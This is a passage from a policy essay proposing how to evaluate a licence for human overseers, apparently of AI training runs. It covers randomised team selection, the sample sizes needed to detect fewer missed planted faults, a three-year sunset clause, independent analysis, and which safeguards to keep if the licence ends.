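In the second stage, the regulator should choose the teams at random. Otherwise the most careful teams might volunteer first, and their results would make the licence look more effective than it is. Suppose overseers without licences miss 30 per cent of planted faults and the regulator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent. It would need about 290 faults in each group if every result were independent. But results from the same person tend to be alike, so it would need about 510, given the spread of ability assumed for the validation study.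 That means about 35 overseers in each group, with 15 faults each. Several companies would have to take part to provide that many people.

The law in the third stage should expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. By then, examiners and training firms will earn money from the licence and will want to keep it, while companies may want to end it whatever the results. A group with no stake in the outcome should therefore analyse the data and publish its findings before the legislature votes. If the licence ends, the companies should keep the limits on how much one person approves, the power to pause a run and the random team audits, since none of these depends on an examination.
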